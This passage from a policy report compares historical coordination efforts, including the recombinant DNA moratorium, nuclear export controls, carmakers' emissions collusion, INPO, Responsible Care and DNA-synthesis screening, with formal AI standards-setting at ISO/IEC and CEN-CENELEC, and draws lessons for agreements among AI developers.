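About 150 people, including journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. After three and a half days, they recommended restarting most of the work under precautions matched to its risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The most dangerous experiments would stay on hold. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that bound the laboratories it funded. Berg later wrote that scientists had observed the moratorium everywhere. This is hard to confirm, but the pause lasted only seven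 months, and few laboratories could do the experiments at the time.

Publicity helped solve the problem that Szilard had been unable to solve. Biologists could see what the signatories were asking, and that some of the field's leading researchers had agreed to stop their own experiments. Academic scientists also had little to gain by cheating, because they build their careers by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed them. An AI developer, in contrast, can profit from a model without revealing how or when it was trained.

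The organisers of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA chose who attended and limited the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and wider ethical questions. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT while local residents studied the risks for themselves.

### The cases side by side

The table gives the two attempts to restrict fission research separate rows because their results were so different.

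| Case | Speed | Depth | Coverage | Compliance | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission appeal, 1939 | About two months from first letter to refusal | High if it had worked | American, British and Danish support, but not France | Collapsed before it took full effect | None outside physics |
| Journal committee, 1940 | Weeks, or about two months on Smyth's dates | High: authors gave up immediate publication | American journals | Almost complete, by official account | None for the public |
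| Jekyll Island, 1910 | About ten days | None beyond silence | Six men | Silence for about twenty years | None for the meeting; Congress debated the plan |
| Nuclear suppliers, from 1974 | Thirteen months | Modest, then much greater from 1992 | Seven countries, now 48 | Left to each government; some disputed sales | Secret guidelines until 1978; meetings still closed |
| Basel accord, 1988 | About four years | Substantial, with loopholes | Twelve countries, then most with international banks | High on paper, uneven in practice | Public draft and final text; closed meetings |
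| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Three months to the letter, ten to Asilomar | High but brief | Addressed to scientists everywhere | Apparently complete | Public letter, press present, few outsiders with a say |

Jekyll Island was the fastest case because nobody there had to give anything up. The Basel supervisors took years to agree on a minimum capital ratio that would cost their countries' banks a lot of money. For the same reason, an AI company that can sign a joint statement within a day will probably take much longer to accept a pacing agreement.

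The groups with the best compliance mostly worked through people who already controlled something that others needed. Breit had the cooperation of journal editors, supervisors could impose the 8% rule on their banks, and the National Institutes of Health could withhold research money. The governments of the nuclear suppliers each controlled their own export licences. Szilard had only persuasion, and one refusal stopped him. AI developers who agree privately seem closer to his position unless a government, an insurer or a large customer is willing to act on their agreement.

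Publishing the rules also did more than the secret meetings to get outsiders to adopt them, because countries that had never attended a meeting in London or Basel could then use them.

### The attempts nobody hears about

These cases probably make closed groups look more successful than they are. When a secret effort fails, its members have little reason to talk about it and historians have little reason to look for it.

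Suppose people make 100 secret attempts at coordination and 20 succeed. If 90% of the successes eventually become known but only 10% of the failures do, historians will find 18 successes and 8 failures. They will see a success rate of 69% when the real one is 20%. In general, if s is the true success rate, and a and b are the chances that a success and a failure become known, the rate that historians observe is

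s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b).

The same calculation also works backwards, from the known cases to the true success rate. If four out of five known attempts succeeded, and successes were nine times as likely as failures to become known, the true rate would be only 31%. Nobody knows the real values of a and b, so the formula can't correct the historical record, but it shows how misleading a few famous cases can be.

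The secret Jekyll Island meeting became public because its plan influenced Congress and people then fought over the credit. The participants began to admit their roles only after Carter Glass, a sponsor of the Federal Reserve Act, claimed credit for the act's main ideas in a 1927 memoir. Warburg answered in 1930 with a two-volume book that compared the bills line by line, and the first authorised account of the meeting appeared in Aldrich's biography that year.

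Historians know Szilard's appeal in detail, which is unusual for a failed appeal, because it concerned the most famous weapon in history and many of the people involved kept papers or gave interviews. An equally serious appeal about a technology that turned out to be harmless might have left only a few forgotten letters.

Even successful groups leave incomplete records. Researchers have not found the American records of the nuclear suppliers' first London meeting in April 1975, and French law has closed France's nuclear records indefinitely since 2008, so France's reasons for joining are known largely from American documents. Some successes are probably missing too, because an agreement to leave something alone can work for years without giving anybody a reason to mention it. The surviving records could understate or exaggerate success in a particular field, but exaggeration is more likely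 overall because people have an incentive to boast about success.

One way to reduce this problem is to list many informal bodies and study them all, famous or not. The political scientists Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal did this for groups of governments in *Organization without delegation* (2013) and later work. They included bodies that have no founding treaty or independent secretariat, but whose member states share an explicit purpose and meet regularly. The Nuclear Suppliers Group fits this description. They argue that governments choose such bodies when they want speed, flexibility and control over information, and choose formal organisations when they need binding commitments, collective oversight or permanent staff.

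Charles Roger, in *The Origins of Informality* (2020), also found that informal organisations had become much more common, but put more weight on domestic politics as the reason. A government that would struggle to get a treaty through its legislature can join an informal body without its approval. Independent regulators, such as the supervisors in Basel, can use informal bodies to work with foreign colleagues while keeping control of their own policies.

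This research shows that Basel and the Nuclear Suppliers Group belong to a large and growing category, but it is only a partial check on whether such bodies succeed. A body has to hold regular meetings and leave some public trace to get on a list, so the lists omit one-off appeals like Szilard's and groups that stay secret. They also mostly record who belongs and how a body works, which is little evidence of whether its members behaved differently as a result. If Roger is right that some governments choose informal bodies because they are easy to join, the number of such bodies could keep growing even if many achieve very little.

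## Rival companies that coordinated on safety and pollution control

Competing companies can agree on a minimum level of safety, which protects careful companies from careless ones. They can also agree not to exceed a certain level, so that none of them has to keep up with a safer rival.

### American carmakers and smog

In the 1950s, scientists traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust. American carmakers worked on the problem together through their trade association, and in July 1955 they agreed to license their patents on pollution-control devices to one another. The agreement gave each company access to the others' inventions, but it also left each with little to gain from inventing something first.

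The federal government had encouraged the car companies to cooperate, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. But in January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and the Automobile Manufacturers Association, accusing them of "hindering and delaying" pollution controls from as early as 1953. It listed seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators but didn't sue them.

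To see why carmakers might want to delay pollution controls together, suppose a device that cuts emissions adds $50 to the cost of a car. Few drivers would pay for it, because one cleaner car makes no noticeable difference to the air. But if one company fits the device and it works, regulators know they can require it on every car. The other companies therefore want the first one to hold back. As long as they all say the technology isn't ready, officials will struggle to prove them wrong.

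California law required exhaust controls once state officials had approved two suitable devices. The carmakers said they couldn't be ready before the 1967 models, but after the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers in 1964, they managed to put their own systems on the 1966 models.

The companies settled the federal case through a consent decree in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether they had conspired or how much cleaner the air would otherwise have been. The decree barred them from sharing confidential information about emissions technology and from presenting a united position to regulators, according to the legal digest ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981).

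The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California loosened the settlement's terms in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982). It let the companies research pollution controls together but still forbade them to agree to delay installing them. They could file joint statements with regulators, but couldn't promise each other not to file their own. Anyone could ask for a royalty-free licence to the patents the companies had pooled before the settlement.

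The association also had to give the Environmental Protection Agency the technical reports that its members had exchanged in the two years before the settlement. These range from reports on engine idle speeds to a Toyota paper on catalytic converters. The companies evidently did a lot of real engineering together, so an observer could have attended many of their meetings without noticing anything wrong.

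### German carmakers and diesel exhaust

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs. Carmakers can remove most of these gases by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. More AdBlue cleans the exhaust better, but the car then needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

Between June 2009 and October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held frequent technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust, according to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen for emissions technology* (2021). They coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. In a press release reprinted in Sharing4Good's *Antitrust*, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the companies had avoided competing on the technology's "full potential to clean better than what is required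 by law". Such an agreement has negative depth, meaning that under it members do less for safety than some of them might have done alone.

In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

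This was the Commission's first fine solely for collusion to restrict technical development, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021). Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case* notes that the Commission reduced the companies' fines by 20%. The Commission did not object to some of their other joint work, such as standardising the opening through which drivers refill the AdBlue tank.

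BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* (2021) argues that the talks never influenced the company's products and points out that the Commission dropped most of its charges. BMW has an obvious interest in this account, but it might have chosen the same tanks without the meetings. In that case, the companies broke the law without making BMW's cars any dirtier.

Daimler's immunity makes secret agreements of this kind riskier for their members, because each company has to worry that another will confess first and avoid the fine. A small cartel faces this risk even if nobody outside it suspects anything.

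### Nuclear operators grade each other

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 damaged public trust in every American nuclear operator. The industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). This took about nine months. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO.

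Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that INPO inspects 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months. Its teams include staff from other utilities, who know from experience how a well-run control room operates. INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but discusses them with the chief executives at a private annual meeting.

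These meetings seem uncomfortable for the executives with the worst plants. Jim von Suskil of NRG Energy told Claims Journal that chief executives "are really challenged by their peers" about their decisions and results. Michael Morris, who then ran American Electric Power, said, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

A bad grade can also cost a utility money. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Federal law gives the utilities another reason to watch each other. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, all the operators share the excess cost, up to a cap of more than $150 million per reactor.

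The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its private assessment of a plant. The NRC then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

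Peer pressure sometimes needed a regulator's backing. For years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then judged the owner's recovery plan inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left.

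In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes the nuclear industry's self-regulation through INPO as a surprising success. The safety record did improve. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the mid-1990s. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience, so not all of the improvement can be credited to INPO.

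INPO and the NRC can also both miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. And a regulator that relies on an industry body may become less demanding. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group POGO, accuses the NRC of giving in to the industry. Its title comes from a remark by an NRC official in 1987.

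### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Webb's *Voluntary Codes* records that the president of the Canadian chemical producers' association later warned that one company's mistake would leave every company "tarred by the same brush". Canadian companies launched a joint safety programme, Responsible Care, in 1985. The American association adopted it in 1989, by which time public opinion had turned against the industry. The share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

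The American association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Companies had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes didn't specify results. For example, they required a company to keep reducing its waste without setting an amount, and King and Lenox point out that using less office paper could have been enough. Each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

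King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, using the emissions that American factories had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. Their data cover 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, dividing 1 by the number of pounds a company can spill before it has to report the accident. That limit is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally emit that year. A plant's score is the difference between its actual and expected emissions, and a company's score is the average for its plants, weighted by their size.

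The companies that joined had worse scores than others in their sectors. Polluters may have wanted the protection of a respected programme, or they may have had more to learn from it.

Members' scores then improved more slowly than those of non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year, about 6% of the standard deviation of companies' scores. It was statistically significant, but not after King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies. That test provides little evidence about companies that were members throughout, because it relies on those that joined or left during the period.

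A second comparison covers how quickly companies cut their total toxicity-weighted emissions before and after the programme began. The table shows the change in the annual rate of reduction, in percentage points, from King and Lenox's estimates.

| Comparison | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Up 10.8 | Up 1.7 |
| Companies, controlling for permanent differences | Up 11.9 | Up 1.1 |
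| Plants | Up 13.1 | Up 5.7 |
| Plants, controlling for permanent differences | Up 19.3 | Up 10.7 |

The difference between members and non-members is statistically significant in all four versions. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but non-members accounted for most of the acceleration. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have led activists and officials to focus on non-members. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, and that their models explain little of the variation between companies.

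Later research makes the case against the programme stronger on pollution but weaker on accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants, after trying to correct for the kinds of companies that choose to join. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, by the same researchers using similar data, found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. Another method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

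The companies' own interests could explain this pattern. An explosion destroys equipment and makes headlines that hurt the whole industry, so a company has good reason to prevent one at its own plant and to help others do the same. Routine emissions mostly harm people outside the factory, so companies have less reason to reduce them. King and Lenox argue that the companies were trying to protect their reputation, which a trade association can do by changing public perceptions without reducing pollution.

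In 2002, the industry replied to the criticism by pointing to a new management system and security checks by outside auditors, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member needed certification from an independent auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents either. These findings don't prove that the audits were useless, but checking whether a company has a waste-reduction programme may not change how much it emits.

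### Screening orders for DNA

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order, so a customer could try to buy parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a joint screening protocol. Members compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences, have experts review suspicious matches, and check who the customer is. Screening costs money and delays some legitimate orders, so a company that screened alone could lose business to faster competitors.

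The consortium has long estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. This is good coverage for a voluntary scheme, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. If no supplier outside the consortium screened, a buyer who picked suppliers at random, in proportion to their capacity, would reach an unscreened one on the first try about 20% of the time, and a buyer who searched for one could succeed every time. Some outside suppliers do screen, so the unscreened share is smaller than that, but laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on the premises.

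Suppliers that screen orders can still miss dangerous ones. In a test made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The orders came from a genuine biosecurity organisation, so an unknown buyer might have found it harder to get the fragments.

American screening guidance has been voluntary since 2010. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025, days after it took effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

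### Why some arrangements raised safety

Three conditions could explain the different results: whether one company's accident hurts its competitors, whether outsiders can inspect, and whether a regulator can punish.

| Case | One company's accident hurts the rest | Outsiders can inspect | A regulator can punish | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American carmakers | Hardly, since everyone's cars made the smog | They could test cars, but not what companies were able to build | Only for missing a legal standard | Probably held it back |
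| German carmakers | Hardly | The same | The same | Held it back, though BMW denies any effect on its cars |
| INPO | Strongly | Other utilities and the NRC | Yes, by closing a plant | Probably raised it a lot |
| Responsible Care | Strongly for disasters, weakly for routine emissions | Public emissions data, then auditors from 2005 | For breaking the law, but not the codes | Fewer accidents, possibly more pollution |
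| Gene-synthesis screening | Probably | Test orders, but little access to the companies | Not under the voluntary American guidance | More screening, with an unknown effect on harm |

A shared reputation helps explain why companies start these programmes. Nash finds that American trade associations imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusted or thought unsafe. Chemical companies also had a shared reputation, but it didn't make members cut their pollution faster. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points to the temptation, described by Olson, to let others do the work.

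Inspection alone did little for Responsible Care. Anyone could look up an American chemical plant's reported emissions, although King and Lenox had to do much work to turn those figures into a fair comparison. Inspection is even less useful when companies hide what they are able to do. A government laboratory could measure a German diesel car's exhaust and confirm that it met the legal limit, but it couldn't tell that the manufacturer knew how to make it cleaner.

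Of the three conditions, the threat of punishment fits the cases best. King and Lenox reach a similar conclusion by comparing INPO with Responsible Care, and suggest that such programmes may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". But five cases are too few to separate the effects of the three conditions, especially as the nuclear industry had all of them at once. The threat of punishment also isn't enough by itself, because the German carmakers faced regulators with real powers and still agreed to do little more than the law required.

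The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) aimed higher than the legal minimum, and its members had money at stake when another member fell short. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) mattered mostly when peer pressure failed. Both seem necessary, since peers can push a company beyond the minimum and a regulator can deal with one that ignores its peers.

It also helps if the organisation that checks safety doesn't lobby against regulation. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, a US government inquiry, found that the American Petroleum Institute had promoted voluntary safety practices while resisting a compulsory safety-management system for offshore drilling. The government required one in 2010, after the disaster and almost two decades after Britain adopted the approach. INPO leaves lobbying to a separate trade association.

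A useful test of an agreement among AI developers is whether it lets members do more for safety than they promised. INPO and the DNA screening protocol allow this, while the German carmakers' agreement discouraged it. A pacing agreement is harder to judge because it also limits technical progress, as the American carmakers allegedly did. However, it would delay a product that might endanger the public, rather than a device that would protect it. The agreement would still need to leave each developer free to adopt better safeguards, or it could hold back safety along with capability.

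### Where nuclear utilities differ from AI developers

When the utilities founded INPO, most of them had a local monopoly, and state regulators set their prices. A utility could usually recover the cost of a safety improvement from its customers, who could not switch to another supplier. It also would not lose any business by teaching another utility how to run a reactor. AI developers sell to many of the same customers, and an engineer from one company who inspected another's systems might learn valuable secrets.

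Competition came later to the nuclear industry. From the late 1990s, about half of American reactors were sold to independent companies that competed in open electricity markets. The economists Wolak and Taylor warned that changes in the industry had created new conflicts between public safety and companies' finances. But Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), compared reactors before and after these sales and found that safety didn't get worse and, by some measures, improved.

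This is only partly encouraging for AI developers. The new owners still belonged to INPO and needed a licence from the NRC. They were also selling an identical product, since nobody pays extra for electricity from a more advanced reactor. Safety helped their profits, because a reactor that avoids breakdowns runs for more of the year. An AI developer that delays a model to test it could lose customers, as in the example of Alder and Birch.

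Reactors are also much easier to keep track of than AI models because they stay in one place for decades and need a licence to run legally. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports only 66 American sites. A visit every two years can work when a plant changes slowly, but an AI developer may release several new models in that time and use others internally that outsiders never see.

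## How formal standards bodies work, and how small groups shape them

If a standard takes three years to write, the AI models may be very different by the time it is ready. An inspection every two years has much the same problem. In 2026, Anthropic went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 of its safety policy in about five months. Formal standards bodies are slow largely because they give so many people a chance to object. This ought to stop a few companies from controlling the result, but a small group that brings a finished draft can still shape it.

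### From proposal to published standard

Companies take part in ISO and the IEC through their country's national body, such as the American National Standards Institute, and can't vote themselves. On each subject, a national body can be a participating member, which must vote and contribute to meetings, or an observer, which may comment and attend.

The table shows the stages a standard goes through under the current directives of ISO/IEC (2026). Some details can differ for AI standards, because ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023) contains extra procedures for the joint committee that oversees information technology.

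| Stage | Who takes part | Condition for moving on | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating countries vote | Two-thirds in favour, and at least five supply experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair agrees |
| Preparation | A working group of experts | Consensus on a working draft | No fixed period |
| Committee | Participating countries and observers comment | The chair judges that there is consensus | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
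| Enquiry | All national bodies may vote | Two-thirds of participating countries' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies may vote | The same | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC staff correct errors | None | 6 weeks |

If a country proposes a new standard to the AI committee and all 45 participating countries vote, at least 30 must be in favour, but only five of those in favour have to supply experts. The proposer nominates the project leader and should provide a first draft if it can. Other countries can change the draft later, but they start from the proposer's choices about what the standard covers. Widening the standard's scope takes another two-thirds vote.

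ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from an important part of the interests concerned. The agreement doesn't have to be unanimous. The committee's leaders decide which interests count and whether the opposition is sustained. They must try to resolve a sustained objection but can go ahead if they fail, and the objectors can then appeal. A chair therefore has considerable power at this stage, despite having no vote.

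In the later votes, a draft needs support from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes, including observers', can be against it. The second threshold can be harder to meet. If only the 45 participating countries vote, 15 votes against would satisfy the two-thirds rule, but the draft can pass with at most 11. If the committee's 25 observers also vote and all support the draft, it can pass with 15 against. Abstentions and votes against without technical comments don't count. If 15 of the 45 abstain and no observers vote, eight votes against would block the draft. No single country can block a draft, whereas every government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group formally has a veto.

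The consultation and voting periods total 38 weeks by default. A committee can cut this to 20 weeks by shortening the first vote, skipping the committee stage and publishing straight after a successful enquiry that leads to no technical changes. The rest of the time goes into writing drafts and answering comments, because the committee must respond to every comment.

ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that hasn't reached the approval stage after 36 months, although they can allow one extension of up to 12 months. This deadline pressures committees to finish, but it also gives opponents a reason to stall. The committee must review the first edition of a standard within five years of publication. It can start a revision sooner, and will probably need to for any standard that describes how to test a frontier model.

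Standards that go through this elaborate procedure carry weight outside ISO and the IEC. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* explains that the rules protect six principles, including openness, transparency and consensus, that the World Trade Organization uses to decide whether a standard is international. A private group can write a better text in a month, but that text won't have the same status.

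### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of a frontier developer

The AI committee issued ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, under an earlier edition of the rules. It is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs itself, not the quality of its products.

A developer that follows the standard has to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on individuals and society. It must also keep records, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and fix the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls covering areas such as data, documentation and suppliers. The developer compares its measures with this list and explains any omissions. An outside auditor can then certify that the developer's management system meets the standard.

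The standard lets each developer decide how much risk to accept, then requires it to manage its AI consistently with that decision. It doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be or specify when a developer should delay a release. It also contains no capability threshold, no required test for help with biological weapons, and no minimum protection against a government trying to steal a model.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001. Thirteen months later, it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. The standard did not require it to make or keep such a pledge.

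ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore cover a very wide range of organisations, but in little depth. A bank or hospital can follow the same standard as OpenAI because it leaves the hardest questions for each organisation to answer. Certification can still be useful, for example by revealing that nobody is responsible for checking a model before release. But outside certification had no detectable effect on the emissions of Responsible Care's members, which is a reason for caution.

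### Europe's late AI standards

The EU gives some standards legal force without making them compulsory. If the European Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, the law presumes that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirements. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show compliance some other way. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission checks that a standard accurately reflects the AI Act before citing it.

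In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment, education and law enforcement. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025. The request came more than a year before the AI Act's final text appeared, so the two bodies began work on standards for a law that could still change.

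The experts also chose to write more of the material themselves. In September 2024, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5*, from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reported that the joint European AI committee, JTC 21, had declined to develop two key standards with ISO/IEC. A separate European text takes more drafting but can follow the AI Act more closely.

After the second missed deadline, CEN and CENELEC changed their procedures. On 30 September 2025, their technical boards postponed new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). In mid-October, they asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip its final vote if its enquiry was positive. By December, a new timetable strictly limited the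 time for resolving comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). In slides included in a Council of the EU document, national bodies were asked to send high-quality comments reflecting national consensus.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the October package exceptional and temporary, and stresses that everyone can still comment during the enquiry. But if a standard skips the final vote, the committee deals with those comments only in the next version, so a serious mistake could still be published even if someone pointed it out in time. Under pressure, an open body gave much of the drafting to a small group, which is what critics of informal coordination fear from AI companies. Unlike a private agreement, though, the group's drafts still had to go through working groups and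 a public enquiry.

Despite the changes, the EU amended the AI Act in May 2026 to delay the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing. The duties for systems in areas such as employment now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The first harmonised AI standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. EVS, the Estonian standards body, says it gives companies a clearer way to show that they comply with Article 17 of the AI Act, which applies to providers of high-risk systems. The enquiry began on 30 October 2025, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*. A later entry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, lists a formal approval vote closing on 11 June 2026, so the standard apparently didn't use the new shortcut. Digital Policy Alert's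 *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives July as the month of adoption and October as the month the standard takes legal effect, about 41 months after the Commission's request.

The next drafts include CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity and *prEN 18229-1* on logging (the records a system keeps of its own operation).

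| Standard | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted 12 July 2026; legal effect from 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry began 7 May 2026; publication forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry began 28 May 2026; publication forecast for 30 May 2027 |
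| Other requested standards | Including accuracy, bias and data | Still in development in October 2026 |

The cybersecurity and logging standards are forecast to miss the late 2026 target. The Commission took about three months after EN 18286 was adopted to give it legal effect. If it takes as long with the logging standard, companies will have about three months to use it before the first high-risk duties start.

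JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 in development, according to a list on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. One of the published standards sets out competence requirements for professional AI ethicists.

Most of this affects frontier developers only indirectly. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, the AI Act category that includes the large models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. It directs their developers to a code of practice, which can help them comply but doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. That same month, the Commission proposed reforms that it expects to cut the average time for developing a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). At those averages, a standard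 for general-purpose models requested in late 2026 would arrive in 2032 under the current system, or 2030 under the proposed one.

### Who writes the European standards

In January 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted came from companies or consultancies. It later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the work was "dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open up minutes and working documents.

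In its reply, the European Commission said its digital department held no documents showing which organisations the experts came from. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers on the committee, but they couldn't vote and didn't take part in drafting. The Commission argued that it controls the process in other ways. It decides what to request, receives progress reports every six months and checks each finished standard before citing it. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Parliament and national governments can also object to a standard after the Commission cites it.

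These checks mostly test whether a text meets the law, and are less useful for finding out whether one company's experts persuaded the others to leave something out. An official can attend a meeting and hear a technical argument without knowing which client is paying the consultant who makes it.

CEN and CENELEC say JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation in the history of European AI standards. That could be true even if Corporate Europe Observatory's count is right. Many charities, unlike companies, can't afford to pay an engineer to attend years of meetings. But a count of people is only a rough guide to influence, because company experts often disagree with each other, and one respected academic may change more of a draft than five people who rarely speak.

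The dispute matters more because harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the 2016 *James Elliott* case. If a high-risk system harms someone, their case may depend on a standard, so they have good reason to ask who wrote it. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for greater transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

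Companies keep their influence when standards go unwritten. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that when a law requires "accuracy" or "human oversight" and no standard defines them, each company writes its own definition, and courts may come to rely on it. The article also says companies in standards groups have incentives to keep the standards vague. A company that wants weak rules can therefore benefit from a standard that is vague or late.

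### How commercial stakes slow agreement

Participants may also delay a standard because each wants its own technology to win. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two imaginary companies from earlier, each propose a way for AI agents to identify themselves to websites. Any common standard is worth 10 units to each company, and the company whose design wins gets 4 more. Alder's design is currently better, so if they agree now, Alder gets 14 and Birch gets 10.

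Birch could instead insist on another round of meetings. This lowers each company's payoff by 1 unit and gives Birch a 50% chance of producing the better design. Its expected payoff is half of 14 plus half of 10, minus 1, which is 11. Birch therefore holds out, even though doing so reduces the two companies' combined payoff from 24 to 22.

Alder could offer a concession worth 1 unit to Birch, such as changing its design to suit Birch's products. If Alder loses 2 units by doing this, it still gets 12 by settling now, compared with 11 if they continue, so both accept. If Alder loses 4, it gets only 10 by settling and prefers to continue. A cash payment would often be cheaper, but standards bodies restrict such payments, partly because of antitrust law.

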